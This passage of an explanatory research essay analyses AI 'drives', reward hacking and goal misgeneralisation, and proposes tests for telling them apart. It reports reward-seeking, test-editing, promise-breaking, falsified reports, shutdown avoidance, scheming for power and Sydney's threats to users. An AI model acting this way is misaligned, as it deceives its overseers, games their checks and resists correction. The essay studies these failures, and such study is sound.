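A drive does less damage if it stops at some point. Thirst ends when a person has drunk enough, whereas fear and ambition can keep growing. Steinhardt points out that healthy organisms eventually turn down most of their drives, because a drive without limits disrupts everything else. He expects AI systems trained on a wide range of situations to learn to limit their drives too, because an unlimited drive would take over too much of a system's behaviour and lower its reward.

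Suppose the support agent trains on 100 open items with a sound grader. Closing is right for 90 of them, and the agent earns a point for each one it closes. The other ten should stay open, perhaps because a colleague is on holiday, and the agent loses a point for each of those it closes. An agent that closes everything scores 80, while one that closes only the 90 scores 90, so training favours this limit on closing, provided that the agent can recognise the ten.

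Steinhardt lists three exceptions, one of which is drives so broadly useful that training may never need to restrain them. His examples are modelling the world and convincing others that the system is useful and well-meaning. The second is more worrying, because a convincing impression can earn a good rating whether or not it is true.

Fine-tuning can also remove a limit that earlier training had put in place. The company might go on to train its agent only on password resets, all of which should be closed. If the agent's caution makes it leave five resets out of 100 open, it earns 95 points instead of 100, so the new training discourages the caution that the earlier training taught.

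The last exception is a drive that is rarely active. If it helps whenever it appears in training, the system is never trained on a case in which it goes too far. Steinhardt's example is a drive to limit the spread of harmful information. In training, it may consistently help a model refuse harmful requests, but after release it may lead the model to threaten its users. This is his second possible explanation for Sydney's threats, besides the instruction to keep the rules secret, and he doesn't choose between them.

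He concludes that, without countermeasures, systems will have at least some drives that training has failed to regulate, and that a single drive could dominate a system if it reinforces itself enough. He argues from incentives and offers no measurements of how often limits form or fail. His argument also relies on the grader penalising excess, which the closure-counting grader never did. Varied training might still restrain that agent a little, because re-closing tickets takes time away from other rewarded work, but a faulty reward gives much weaker protection than a sound one. The argument is therefore more reassuring about emergent drives than about those that come from reward hacking.

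Developers might also be able to satisfy some unwanted drives, as water satisfies thirst. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to score its behaviour highly, which a developer could easily arrange. The proposal depends on the drive stopping once it is satisfied, and its author doesn't expect it to work indefinitely as AIs become more capable.

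### How widely does a drive have to appear?

Steinhardt requires a drive to be coherent and persistent, but not to appear everywhere. He writes that drives "may only sometimes be present". A stricter definition would also require the same tendency to appear in many contexts, as it does in the agent that closes tickets, reviews and calendar questions. This definition would classify some familiar cases differently.

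| Behaviour | Drive on the broad usage? | Drive on the strict usage? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a fact and drops it when the user objects | No | No |
| A chatbot argues for a whole conversation that the year is 2022 | Yes | No, unless it does the same on other subjects |
| An agent re-closes every reopened ticket but behaves normally outside the inbox | Yes | No |
| An agent closes tickets, reviews and calendar questions early and undoes attempts to reopen them | Yes | Yes |
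| A model agrees with users on many subjects, one reply at a time | No | No |

The strict usage has some merit. A flaw in one grader can easily explain stubborn behaviour in one inbox, but the same behaviour in three unrelated jobs suggests that the system has learned something more general. The strict usage also stops people from claiming to have found a "drive" based on one bad conversation.

However, requiring a drive to appear in several contexts leaves out the rarely active drives in Steinhardt's third exception, which are among those that training is least likely to have limited. It also makes the label depend on how one counts contexts. A billing inbox and a technical inbox might be one context or two, so reorganising a support desk could change whether an agent's tendency counts as a drive. It seems better to keep the broad usage and report separately how widely the tendency has been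 seen, for instance as "a drive to close things, so far seen only in the inbox". An engineer then knows both that the behaviour persists and where someone has looked for it.

Drives that depend on context may even be the normal case. Quintin Pope, who researches shard theory, an account of how humans and neural networks form values, discussed this question on the podcast AXRP (2023). The episode contrasts a picture of superhuman AI as a ruthless, coherent optimiser with a picture of it as a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". In the second picture, it would be normal for a drive to be inactive in most situations.

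### Drives that follow from having a goal

In an older use of the word, a drive is a tendency found across many AI systems, rather than across many contexts. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain drives, which he describes as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* likewise applies the term to tendencies that virtually any AI system would have by default.

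Omohundro derives these drives from the assumption that a system has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it, not from observing systems. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Improving its own software would help in every later game, so it has a strong reason to do so. A careless change might alter its goal and spoil all those games, so it also has a reason to study its own workings and protect the goal. The same goal gives it reasons to prevent anyone from turning it off, since it would then play no more chess, and to acquire more computing power, energy and money, which would help it play better. His website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), adds copying to the list, because a robot with copies of itself in many places loses less when someone destroys one of them.

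A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can keep spending money to travel in circles without ending up better off. Omohundro also argues that a system able to rewrite itself will remove such circular preferences. In the limit, it will act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

He admits that a system might change its own utility function if the function referred to itself in an odd way, if storing it took up too much space, or if adding a visible taste for revenge would deter enemies. The details of the goal matter too. The chess robot will have a register that counts games won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, but this gains it nothing if its goal is to win real games.

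Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, calls this line of thought misguided as an account of the AI systems we already have. An ordinary chess program is a good counterexample. It searches through board positions, and none of them represents being unplugged, so it can't prefer futures in which it stays on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, thinks the logic is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew. The logic does hold for a system that can foresee being switched off and plan around it, so the dispute is about which systems can do that.

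Steinhardt acknowledges that Omohundro defines "drive" differently, but he builds on the argument. Any sufficiently expansive drive, he writes, would bring these subgoals with it and so push a system towards seeking power. This only follows if the system also chooses its actions by their future effects, which his own definition doesn't require. If the support agent merely closes whatever open item it sees, it has no reason to avoid being switched off. But if it chooses actions by how many items they will leave closed next month, a shutdown, a revoked password and a suspicious manager are all obstacles. Both agents would have a drive in Steinhardt's sense, and their records so far might be identical, but Omohundro's argument applies only to the second.

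### Many drives behind good behaviour

In both of these accounts, a drive becomes noticeable when it causes trouble. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that drives also produce good behaviour. A question-and-answer page on their website, If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Most likely it acquired a whole collection of such preferences, which together lead it to paint the barn red in training.

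On this view, friendly behaviour is a balance between many forces. The balance also depends on the AI's surroundings and intelligence, so a smarter AI, or one with more control over its own inputs, may settle into a different one. The main evidence is an analogy with people, whom evolution "trained" to reproduce but who don't queue up to donate at sperm banks. An online poll offered people the chance to have one of their chromosomes passed on to a million children for one dollar. That is as much genetic material as about 21,739 ordinary children would carry, yet 48.9% of more than 1,500 respondents declined. The page warns against taking the poll too seriously, since some people may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" making the offer.

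In CoinRun, a single training run left one agent with two different stand-ins for the coin. This is limited experimental evidence that training can produce several such preferences in one model, but we can't tell from it whether a large model has dozens of them or a few that match its developers' wishes fairly well.

The MIRI picture also casts doubt on Steinhardt's argument about limits. He expects varied training to teach a system when to hold a drive back, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that restraint is part of the same balance and may shift with the rest of it. For example, an agent that leaves an item open while a colleague is on holiday might have learned that some items need to wait, or only that an out-of-office message in the thread means "don't close". Both rules earn 90 points in training, but an agent following the second would close the item if the colleague forgot to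 set the message.

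## Can one behaviour belong to more than one category?

An agent that leaves an item open only when it sees an out-of-office message has learned a stand-in rule, which suggests goal misgeneralisation. If it also undoes every attempt to reopen an item, it has a drive. Both descriptions can be true because they cover different aspects of the system. "Reward hacking" describes how a behaviour relates to the training signal, in that a faulty grader scores it well. "Goal misgeneralisation" describes how a goal learned in training relates to the conditions the system now works in. "Drive" describes the shape of the behaviour over time, whatever caused it. On this reading, any combination of the three terms can apply to the same system.

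A single act can't be both a reward hack and a misgeneralised goal under the same grader, because the test from the CoinRun discussion asks whether that grader would have rewarded the act. The two can coincide when an agent keeps a goal it learned under one grader after another replaces it. Suppose the quick-ticket agent learned "get tickets closed" from a sound grader, and the company then moves it to a department that counts closures and continues its training there. The old grader would give Monday's closure 0, and the new one gives it 1. The agent's goal has misgeneralised from its training under the old grader, and the agent now also earns reward through a flaw in the new one.

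### The combinations

DeepMind (2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) recounts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. There were more boxes than keys in training. When the test reversed this, the agent still competently collected keys, though it had no use for most of them.

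| Reward hack? | Misgeneralised goal? | Drive? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The robot arm flips the red block |
| No | Yes | No | InstructGPT explains how to shoplift, if its labellers would have preferred a refusal |
| No | No | Yes | None confirmed; Sydney's insistence on the year 2022 would fit if it came from imitating pretraining text |
| Yes | No | Yes | The traffic network keeps blocking on-ramps |
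| No | Yes | Yes | The agent keeps collecting keys it can't use |
| Yes | Yes | No | None known; the quick-ticket agent in its new department would fit if it left reopened tickets alone |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None confirmed; reward-seeking across many tasks is the likeliest candidate |
| No | No | No | The sphere-visiting agent gets stuck when its view is upside down |

The columns aren't fully independent. Pursuing a goal competently usually takes many steps, and taking many coherent steps towards one outcome already counts as a drive in the broad sense. InstructGPT's behaviour falls outside that definition only because it finishes its work in a single reply. The rows that combine a hack with a misgeneralised goal are also hard to fill from the standard experiments. CoinRun and the key experiment each use one correct reward throughout, so neither includes a faulty grader that would reward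 the goal the agent learned.

### The case for exclusive diagnoses

Many researchers instead use the terms as rival explanations. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, present goal misgeneralisation as a subtler mechanism than specification gaming, which is another name for reward hacking. *Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts failures by their main cause, either incorrect rewards in training or the system's inductive biases, meaning whatever leads it to generalise one way rather than another. One could fit drives into such a scheme by reserving the word "drive" for persistent tendencies that neither cause explains.

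The blog post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a stronger argument for keeping the diagnoses separate. It considers a hypothetical AI with two learning processes. One updates its picture of the world, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other uses reward to update what the AI wants. If the second process runs for long enough, the AI's desires closely fit the reward function, including its mistakes, and the AI exploits those mistakes. Stopping the process early reduces this danger but may freeze desires that depend on accidents of early training or generalise badly to new situations. The remedy for one failure can therefore make the other worse, and a developer who confuses them could shorten the process when it should run longer, or the reverse.

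That is an advantage of exclusive diagnoses, which also let a team count its failures without counting any twice. But they require each failure to have one main cause. Suppose 95 of 100 training tickets are password resets with a sound grader, and the grader wrongly rewards early closure on the other five. Those five scores might have pushed the agent towards the goal "get tickets closed", while nothing in the resets trained it towards a narrower one. If correcting the five scores would have prevented the failure, and so would adding more varied tickets, then the choice of "main" cause is arbitrary.

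Exclusive labels also work badly when behaviour changes over time. The agent that closes items everywhere may have started with an exploit in one inbox, and Steinhardt lists reward hacking as a source of drives. With exclusive labels, we would have to pick the day its behaviour stopped being a hack and became a drive. There is no such day if the old counter still rewards the agent for closures in that inbox, because closing items there is still a hack.

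Classifying a behaviour under several categories gives a result that is harder to act on than a single verdict. An engineer may be confident that the behaviour is a reward hack, suspect that it reflects an unwanted drive, and not know whether the system learned the wrong goal. But keeping these judgements separate shows which evidence is missing. It makes sense to ask for one diagnosis of a single act under the grader used at the time, and to use all three terms for the system that produced it.

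### How training selects motives

The terms overlap partly because training acts on a system's motives only through its behaviour. The behavioural selection model, which Mallen proposed in December 2025, is based on this fact. It describes a system in terms of "cognitive patterns", the pieces of internal processing that influence what the system does, from rules of thumb to long-term plans. If a pattern causes actions that score well, training strengthens it, and it gains influence over the system's later behaviour. We should therefore expect a released system to contain the patterns whose actions got them selected.

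Mallen sets this out as a causal graph. One simplified path through it, for an agent that writes code, looks like this:

action → tests pass → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the released model → long-term consequences

A pattern can aim at any point on the path. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up to the model, distinguishes three main families by where that point lies, without claiming that the list is complete:

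- **Fitness-seekers** aim at influence over the released model, or at something just before it on the path, such as reward.
- **Schemers** aim at something further along, such as long-term power, and seek influence because it helps them get there.
- **Kludges** are collections of motives aimed at earlier points, such as passing tests or pleasing the user, which together happen to score well.

Training with the closure-counting grader can't separate a kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer that all close tickets in the same way. The kludge closes them because it has picked up the habits "reply briefly" and "close after replying". The fitness-seeker closes them because closures earn points. The schemer closes them because a good score will keep it in use until it can get hold of the company's accounts. Each earns one point per ticket, in the same number of steps. If all three give every action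 the same probability in every training situation, their expected rewards are equal, so selection by reward can't favour one over another.

Whatever else makes a pattern easy or hard to learn breaks the tie. Training reinforces a single goal that applies everywhere on many kinds of task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over a collection of local habits. But a schemer also has to reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term aim. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might disappear if the model never needs it in training, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is an argument about plausibility, and Redwood Research says in the same post that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

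Fitness-seekers can also have different motives. One might aim for a high reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another might aim only for a high "return" on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. Training normally gives a language model one reward at the end of its work. According to Redwood Research, these two motives then lead to the same behaviour, because every action has the same return. They can lead to different behaviour if each action gets a separate bonus or penalty. An "influence-seeker" instead aims to be the pattern that is active after release, and will give up reward now to get there. Real systems probably have mixtures of such motives, and reflection during use may change them in ways we can't predict from selection during training.

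All three families can produce the same reward hack, so an engineer who sees the hack learns little about which one is present. They may behave very differently after release. If the company stops counting closures, the kludge may keep using the hack out of habit, the fitness-seeker may look for the new measure of success, and the schemer may do whatever keeps its managers satisfied.

### Reward-seeking under all three labels

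Reward-seeking is the hardest behaviour to place in only one category. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as representing a grader and adjusting behaviour to what the model believes that grader rewards. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In one example, a version of an OpenAI model from late in training had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

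Doing what a faulty grader rewards is a reward hack. But Højmark and colleagues stress that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeker with a sound grader may do excellent work. Even the answer 4 needn't be a hack, since the block of data was only text and may not have corresponded to any actual training reward.

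In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report something similar from part of the training of o3, a reasoning model. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a task describes. Metagaming became more common during this training, on both ability and alignment tests, while the observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low. Metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking, because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it. Still, if reward hacking and concern with graders were the same phenomenon, their rates should have risen together.

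Reward-seeking can also be a misgeneralised goal. When every grader is correct, "do what the grader rewards" and "do what the developers want" earn the same score, just as "go right" and "get the coin" did in CoinRun. Højmark and colleagues make this comparison, and add that a model trained with a perfect grader could still misgeneralise if it later works where nobody grades it. In practice, some training graders will have flaws. On tasks with flawed graders, doing what the grader rewards scores higher than doing what the developers want, so training directly reinforces the wrong goal rather than just failing to rule it out. A long training run probably contains both kinds of task, and both can reinforce reward-seeking.

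Ngo and colleagues describe these sources separately. A policy can learn a goal such as being as convincing as possible from consistent errors in the reward, or a stand-in goal from features that happen to accompany reward. It may also become fixated on the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number that a supervisor records. This could happen even if the reward measures what it is meant to, because tampering with the record increases the recorded reward under any reward function.

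Whether reward-seeking is a drive depends on how a model acts when something gets in its way. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested versions of the same OpenAI model with hints about what would score well. Late in training, the model followed hints labelled as a reward and, increasingly, those labelled "score" or "grade", but not those labelled "cost" or "loss". It still followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, after working out the meaning step by step. It sometimes did so even when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that a human would review its reasoning. In some of these cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

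Reaching the same outcome despite several different obstacles looks a lot like a drive. But each of these results comes from a separate prompt, so they are better evidence of a tendency that survives rewording than of one that persists through a long task. OpenAI's report of a model searching its environment for a grader it assumed was there is a closer match to a drive.

The reason behind the behaviour remains unclear. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter argued that a schemer or an influence-seeker would be unlikely to reveal itself with so crude a hack, so the model was probably close to wanting reward for its own sake. The reply was that the model had not yet gone through safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from such a hack. A model with a long-term aim might also have learned to go for the reward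 without thinking about that aim each time. Both accounts fit the transcripts, so it would be premature to treat the transcripts as evidence that this model was harmless in the long run.

### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Steinhardt expects varied training to limit drives, and Ngo and colleagues expect it to remove many of the accidental links between reward and other features. But varied training might also encourage reward-seeking. When coins are placed randomly, going right no longer reliably earns reward, but doing whatever the grader rewards still works on every level. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to find conditions under which more varied training makes reward-seeking prevail over other motivations.

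The model divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s$ the average reward of such attempts and $l$ the average reward of the others, the expected reward on that task is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l.$$

Here $l$ stands for "local skill", meaning tricks and knowledge that work on this task but may not help elsewhere. Suppose $s = 0.6$, $l = 0.3$ and $p = 0.001$. Reward-seeking attempts do twice as well, so training raises $p$, but only slowly, because just one attempt in a thousand is reward-seeking. The other 999 all improve local skill. If $l$ catches up with $s$ before $p$ has grown, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

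If the system trains on $n$ similar tasks at once, a habit of thinking about the grader may carry over from one task to another, whereas a trick for one task may be useless on the rest. If the habit transfers perfectly and the tricks don't transfer at all, the training pressure on $p$ is $n$ times as strong, while each local skill improves no faster than before.

A simplified calculation shows how much variety this takes. If training adjusts the log-odds of reward-seeking in the direction that raises $J$, then while $p$ is small,

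$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx n\,p^{2}\,(s-l).$$

Let $p_0$ be the starting probability, and let $G$ be the gap $s-l$ added up over the time before local skill catches up. Solving the equation gives $1/p_0 - 1/p \approx nG$, so reward-seeking rises sharply once the number of tasks $n$ reaches roughly $1/(p_0 G)$. If $G$ is 10, a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 requires about 100 tasks, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 requires about 1,000. On logarithmic axes, this boundary is a straight line, and *Physics of RL* finds a roughly straight boundary in its fuller model.

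Reward-seeking can also win if it starts level with local skill but improves faster, perhaps because thinking about the grader helps a system discover better strategies. The same pattern appears in the post's simulations of tasks that differ in difficulty and similarity, with up to 10,000 tasks per run, as long as reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skill.

The toy model's conclusion depends mostly on these conditions, and nobody has yet shown that real training meets them. The model lets both kinds of attempt improve with training, but it assumes that skill gained without reasoning about reward doesn't improve the attempts that use such reasoning. It also assumes that every attempt belongs to exactly one of two classes, and that transfers simply add up. The post calls such assumptions strong and unrealistic. One commenter wanted the model to include how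 hard each skill is to learn, which might count against reward-seeking where it depends on local skill anyway. Another point from the comments is that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training could favour general competence at least as much as reward-seeking.

The post proposes an experiment that could settle some of this. Researchers would train a language model to occasionally reason about reward, choose tasks on which that reasoning helps, and then run reinforcement learning on larger and larger sets of those tasks. If the toy model is right, a weaker initial habit should be enough for reward-seeking to take over when the set is larger.

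### Do the labels add anything to the history?

If the company had kept every training ticket, score and checkpoint, an engineer could explain how Monday's closure came about without using any of the three terms. One could reasonably object that the labels then add nothing. "Reward hack" might only be shorthand for "the counter rewarded this 4,000 times", with the number left out.

The labels help predict what will happen when someone intervenes. If the company replaces the closure counter with a check on whether the problem is solved and then retrains the agent, a narrow exploit should fade because it no longer earns reward. The same change would not affect the quick-ticket agent, whose grader already made that check. To test for a drive, the company could take away the "close" button. An agent with a narrow habit of pressing the button could no longer act on it, whereas an agent with a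 drive to close things might ask a colleague to close the ticket.

Ngo and colleagues give an example in which the wrong label would lead to a harmful intervention. Their agent plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what earns reward. Improving the world model helps if the agent fails because that model is poor, but if its model of reward is biased, a better world model makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

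AIs with motives from different families should also behave differently in some situations, even when their training records are identical. Redwood Research suggests honestly offering an AI control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A pure reward-seeker should accept even if its developers would later withdraw it from use as a result, while an influence-seeker should decline so that it stays in use. These predictions depend on the AI believing the offer, which is doubtful for a model that dismisses a warning of human review as a bluff.

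The objection is partly right, because someone who could read a model's entire internal workings could predict its response to each of these changes without any labels. But the company's archive of tickets and scores doesn't contain enough information to do this, since a kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer could all have produced the same archive.

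## Which tests tell the three apart?

The company can test the support agent's motives by running it in new situations, since it can't determine them from the agent's old tickets. Five tests would give the company most of the evidence it needs.

| Test | Question | What a "yes" points to |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Would the training reward have scored this behaviour at least as high as the intended one? | Reward hacking |
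| Shift | Does the failure appear only where conditions depart from training? | Goal misgeneralisation, if the agent is still competent |
| Breadth | Does the behaviour appear in unrelated settings with no grader? | A general tendency |
| Obstacle | Does the agent find another route to the same outcome when someone corrects or blocks it? | A drive |
| Repair | After engineers fix the flaw and retrain the agent, does the behaviour remain in settings that the retraining left alone? | A tendency that no longer depends on the flaw |

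### How each test can mislead

The score test can mislead if the company revised its grader during training, because the model may have learned the behaviour under an older version. A positive result also doesn't prove that the reward taught the behaviour. If the model was already closing tickets early when reinforcement learning began, the habit may come from pretraining, and correcting the reward may not remove it. Comparing checkpoints would show whether the habit grew while the grader was rewarding it.

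For the shift test, engineers run the agent on tickets like those in training and on tickets that differ in one respect, such as how long the problem takes to solve. They should count failures rather than closures, because the quick-ticket agent closes every ticket after one reply but fails only on problems like the missing rows. A reward hack can also produce failures that seem confined to the new tickets. Suppose a grader checks every kind of ticket except exports, which were rare in training. The agent may fail only on exports, and an engineer could easily mistake exports for a new condition, although the grader would have rewarded every one of those failures. An agent that lacks the skill for harder tickets will also fail only on the new ones.

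The breadth test needs a comparison model. If the agent confirms meetings before guests reply, it may do so because the calendar software makes confirming the easiest option, and a checkpoint from before the ticket training might do the same. Even in a setting with no grader, the agent might assume that someone is scoring it. A negative result covers only the settings that the engineers tried, so it can't rule out a drive that needs a particular trigger.

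In the obstacle test, someone reopens the ticket, explains why it should stay open, or removes the button that closes it. If the agent then finds a new route, such as asking a colleague to close the ticket, that is stronger evidence of a drive than if it just closes the ticket again. But an agent told to clear the inbox by Friday may find a new route because it is following instructions. Some agents also work around every obstacle. Engineers can check for this by blocking something unrelated, such as attaching a file. If the agent tries equally hard to attach the file, it is persistent in general, and the test hasn't shown a specific drive to close tickets. An agent that gives up may have no drive, or it may not be clever enough to find another route.

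The repair test changes the agent, so engineers should run it last and on a copy. They correct the grader, retrain the agent on tickets, and confirm that early closing has disappeared there. Then they check settings that the retraining didn't cover, such as calendars. If early closing persists in the tickets, the retraining was too short or the new grader is also flawed, and early confirmations in the calendar would prove little. Researchers apply this test directly when they switch the reward partway through training.

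### The support agent's results

If the engineers ran all five tests on an agent from each of the three histories, they should expect roughly these results:

| Test | Closure-count history | Quick-ticket history | Closing-everywhere history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, for Monday's closure | 1, the same as a real solution | 0 | 1 or 0, depending on its grader |
| Shift | Fails on familiar tickets too | Fails only on problems that one reply can't settle | Depends on how the habit began |
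| Breadth | Handles calendars and reviews normally | Handles calendars and reviews normally | Closes things early there too |
| Obstacle, with no close button | Replies and leaves the ticket open | Could go either way | Finds another way to get the ticket closed |
| Repair | Early closing fades | The grader has no flaw to fix | Early closing may continue outside the inbox |

Suppose the engineers don't know the history of Monday's agent, but still have its grader, its training tickets and an early checkpoint. They start with the score test because it takes minutes. The grader gives Monday's closure 1 point, so the closure is a reward hack under that grader and not a misgeneralised goal. The shift test fits this result, because the agent leaves problems unsolved on old training tickets about as often as on new ones.

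The engineers then give the agent 200 calendar requests in which a guest hasn't replied. It confirms 120 meetings, while the early checkpoint confirms 10. When they disable the "confirm" button, the agent usually emails the guests to say the time is fixed, although it rarely works around other disabled buttons. This evidence favours a drive to close things, alongside the reward hack in the inbox. If the agent had confirmed only 12 meetings, the hack would look like a narrow exploit.

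Finally, the engineers correct the counter and retrain a copy. Early closing disappears from the inbox, but the copy still confirms 110 of the 200 meetings. Correcting the counter therefore removes the hack but leaves most of the wider tendency in place.

### Is the model following the grader?

These results still leave two explanations for the early confirmations. The agent may be pushing towards closure, or it may believe that someone is counting closures in the calendar too. A model can still believe it is being graded after the grader is removed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by changing the model's belief and measuring how much its behaviour changes in response. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

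Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because a model may not believe it or may think it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that taught a model that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Their documents describe what various authorities reward or prefer, but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might just imitate that behaviour.

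Changing one belief isn't enough either. In Python, a program can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or step by step in a for-loop. A model that learns that its grader rewards comprehensions may start writing them to please the grader, but it may also infer that users like them and write them to please users. Højmark and colleagues call this "belief transfer", and it spoiled their preliminary experiments. They had trained models to please one authority, then used documents to teach them about the preferences of one authority at a time. The models' behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

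The solution is to make two authorities disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that an opposing authority $D$ prefers its alternative, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's output has the feature, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap near zero. When the researchers average over several features, they use the log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, where $R$ is the share of programs with the feature. A feature that appears 98% of the time can hardly become more common, and the log-odds are sensitive to small changes near 0% and 100%.

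The experiment compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Besides comprehensions, it used two other harmless style choices: single or double quotation marks, and whether code handles errors gracefully or stops at once.

To check the method, the researchers built three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the right authority in all three. For instance, the grader-pleasing version had an 81-point gap on comprehensions in favour of the grader over users. But on the three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That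 is plausible, but it means the gap can indicate the wrong authority when training has only partly changed a model's preferences.

They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each of the other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authorities in general. The grader's lead clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others.

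The effect extended beyond style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish its work only by breaking that promise. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when taught the reverse. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Results were similar in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

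Both versions of the documents also cut the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. So the difference between conditions is more informative than either rate by itself.

The gap also grew in two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks, where they learned to reward hack by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Redwood Research had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to reward hack than Kimi K2.5, which is mild evidence that the gap measures something real. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit limited to that exploit wouldn't explain the increases.

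The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the new facts while working. Even a large gap doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

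The company could adapt the method to its support agent by teaching two copies different things. One copy would learn that the grader rewards closing items early, while customers want them left open until someone confirms the solution. The other would learn the reverse. If only the first copy closes items early, reward-seeking is a good explanation. If both copies close everything early, the behaviour doesn't depend much on beliefs about the grader, and a drive towards closure becomes more likely.

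### Which features of a scenario matter?

Things other than a belief about the grader might also set off a failure. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues varied twelve features of simulated workplaces to see which ones changed what models did. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They tested 23 language models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples.

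Each environment gives the model a chance to take an unsanctioned action, meaning one that it takes on its own initiative and that violates norms or human intentions. In one, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers call six features "strategic" because they affect whether such an action would serve an AI's goals. The other six are instructions and incidental details.

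| Feature | Strategic? | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A stated goal for the AI | Yes | Among the largest; increased it |
| A conflict between the AI's goals and people's | Yes | Among the largest; increased it |
| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | Yes | Increased it on average, but less consistently |
| Human review of the AI's actions | Yes | Weak and inconsistent |
| Whether the action would achieve its aim | Yes | Small |
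| Whether the AI's reasoning is private | Yes | Inconsistent |
| An instruction to avoid actions people would disapprove of | No | Among the largest; reduced it |
| An instruction to act independently or consult people | No | Among the largest; models tended to comply |
| An instruction on how to reason | No | Smaller |
| The amount of irrelevant material | No | Varied by developer |
| The date of the scenario | No | No consistent direction |
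| The name of the tag around the AI's reasoning | No | Very small |

The researchers set every feature at random in each run, independently of the others, so they could estimate the effects separately. Their statistical model gives the odds of unsanctioned behaviour as

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \exp\big(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})\big),$$

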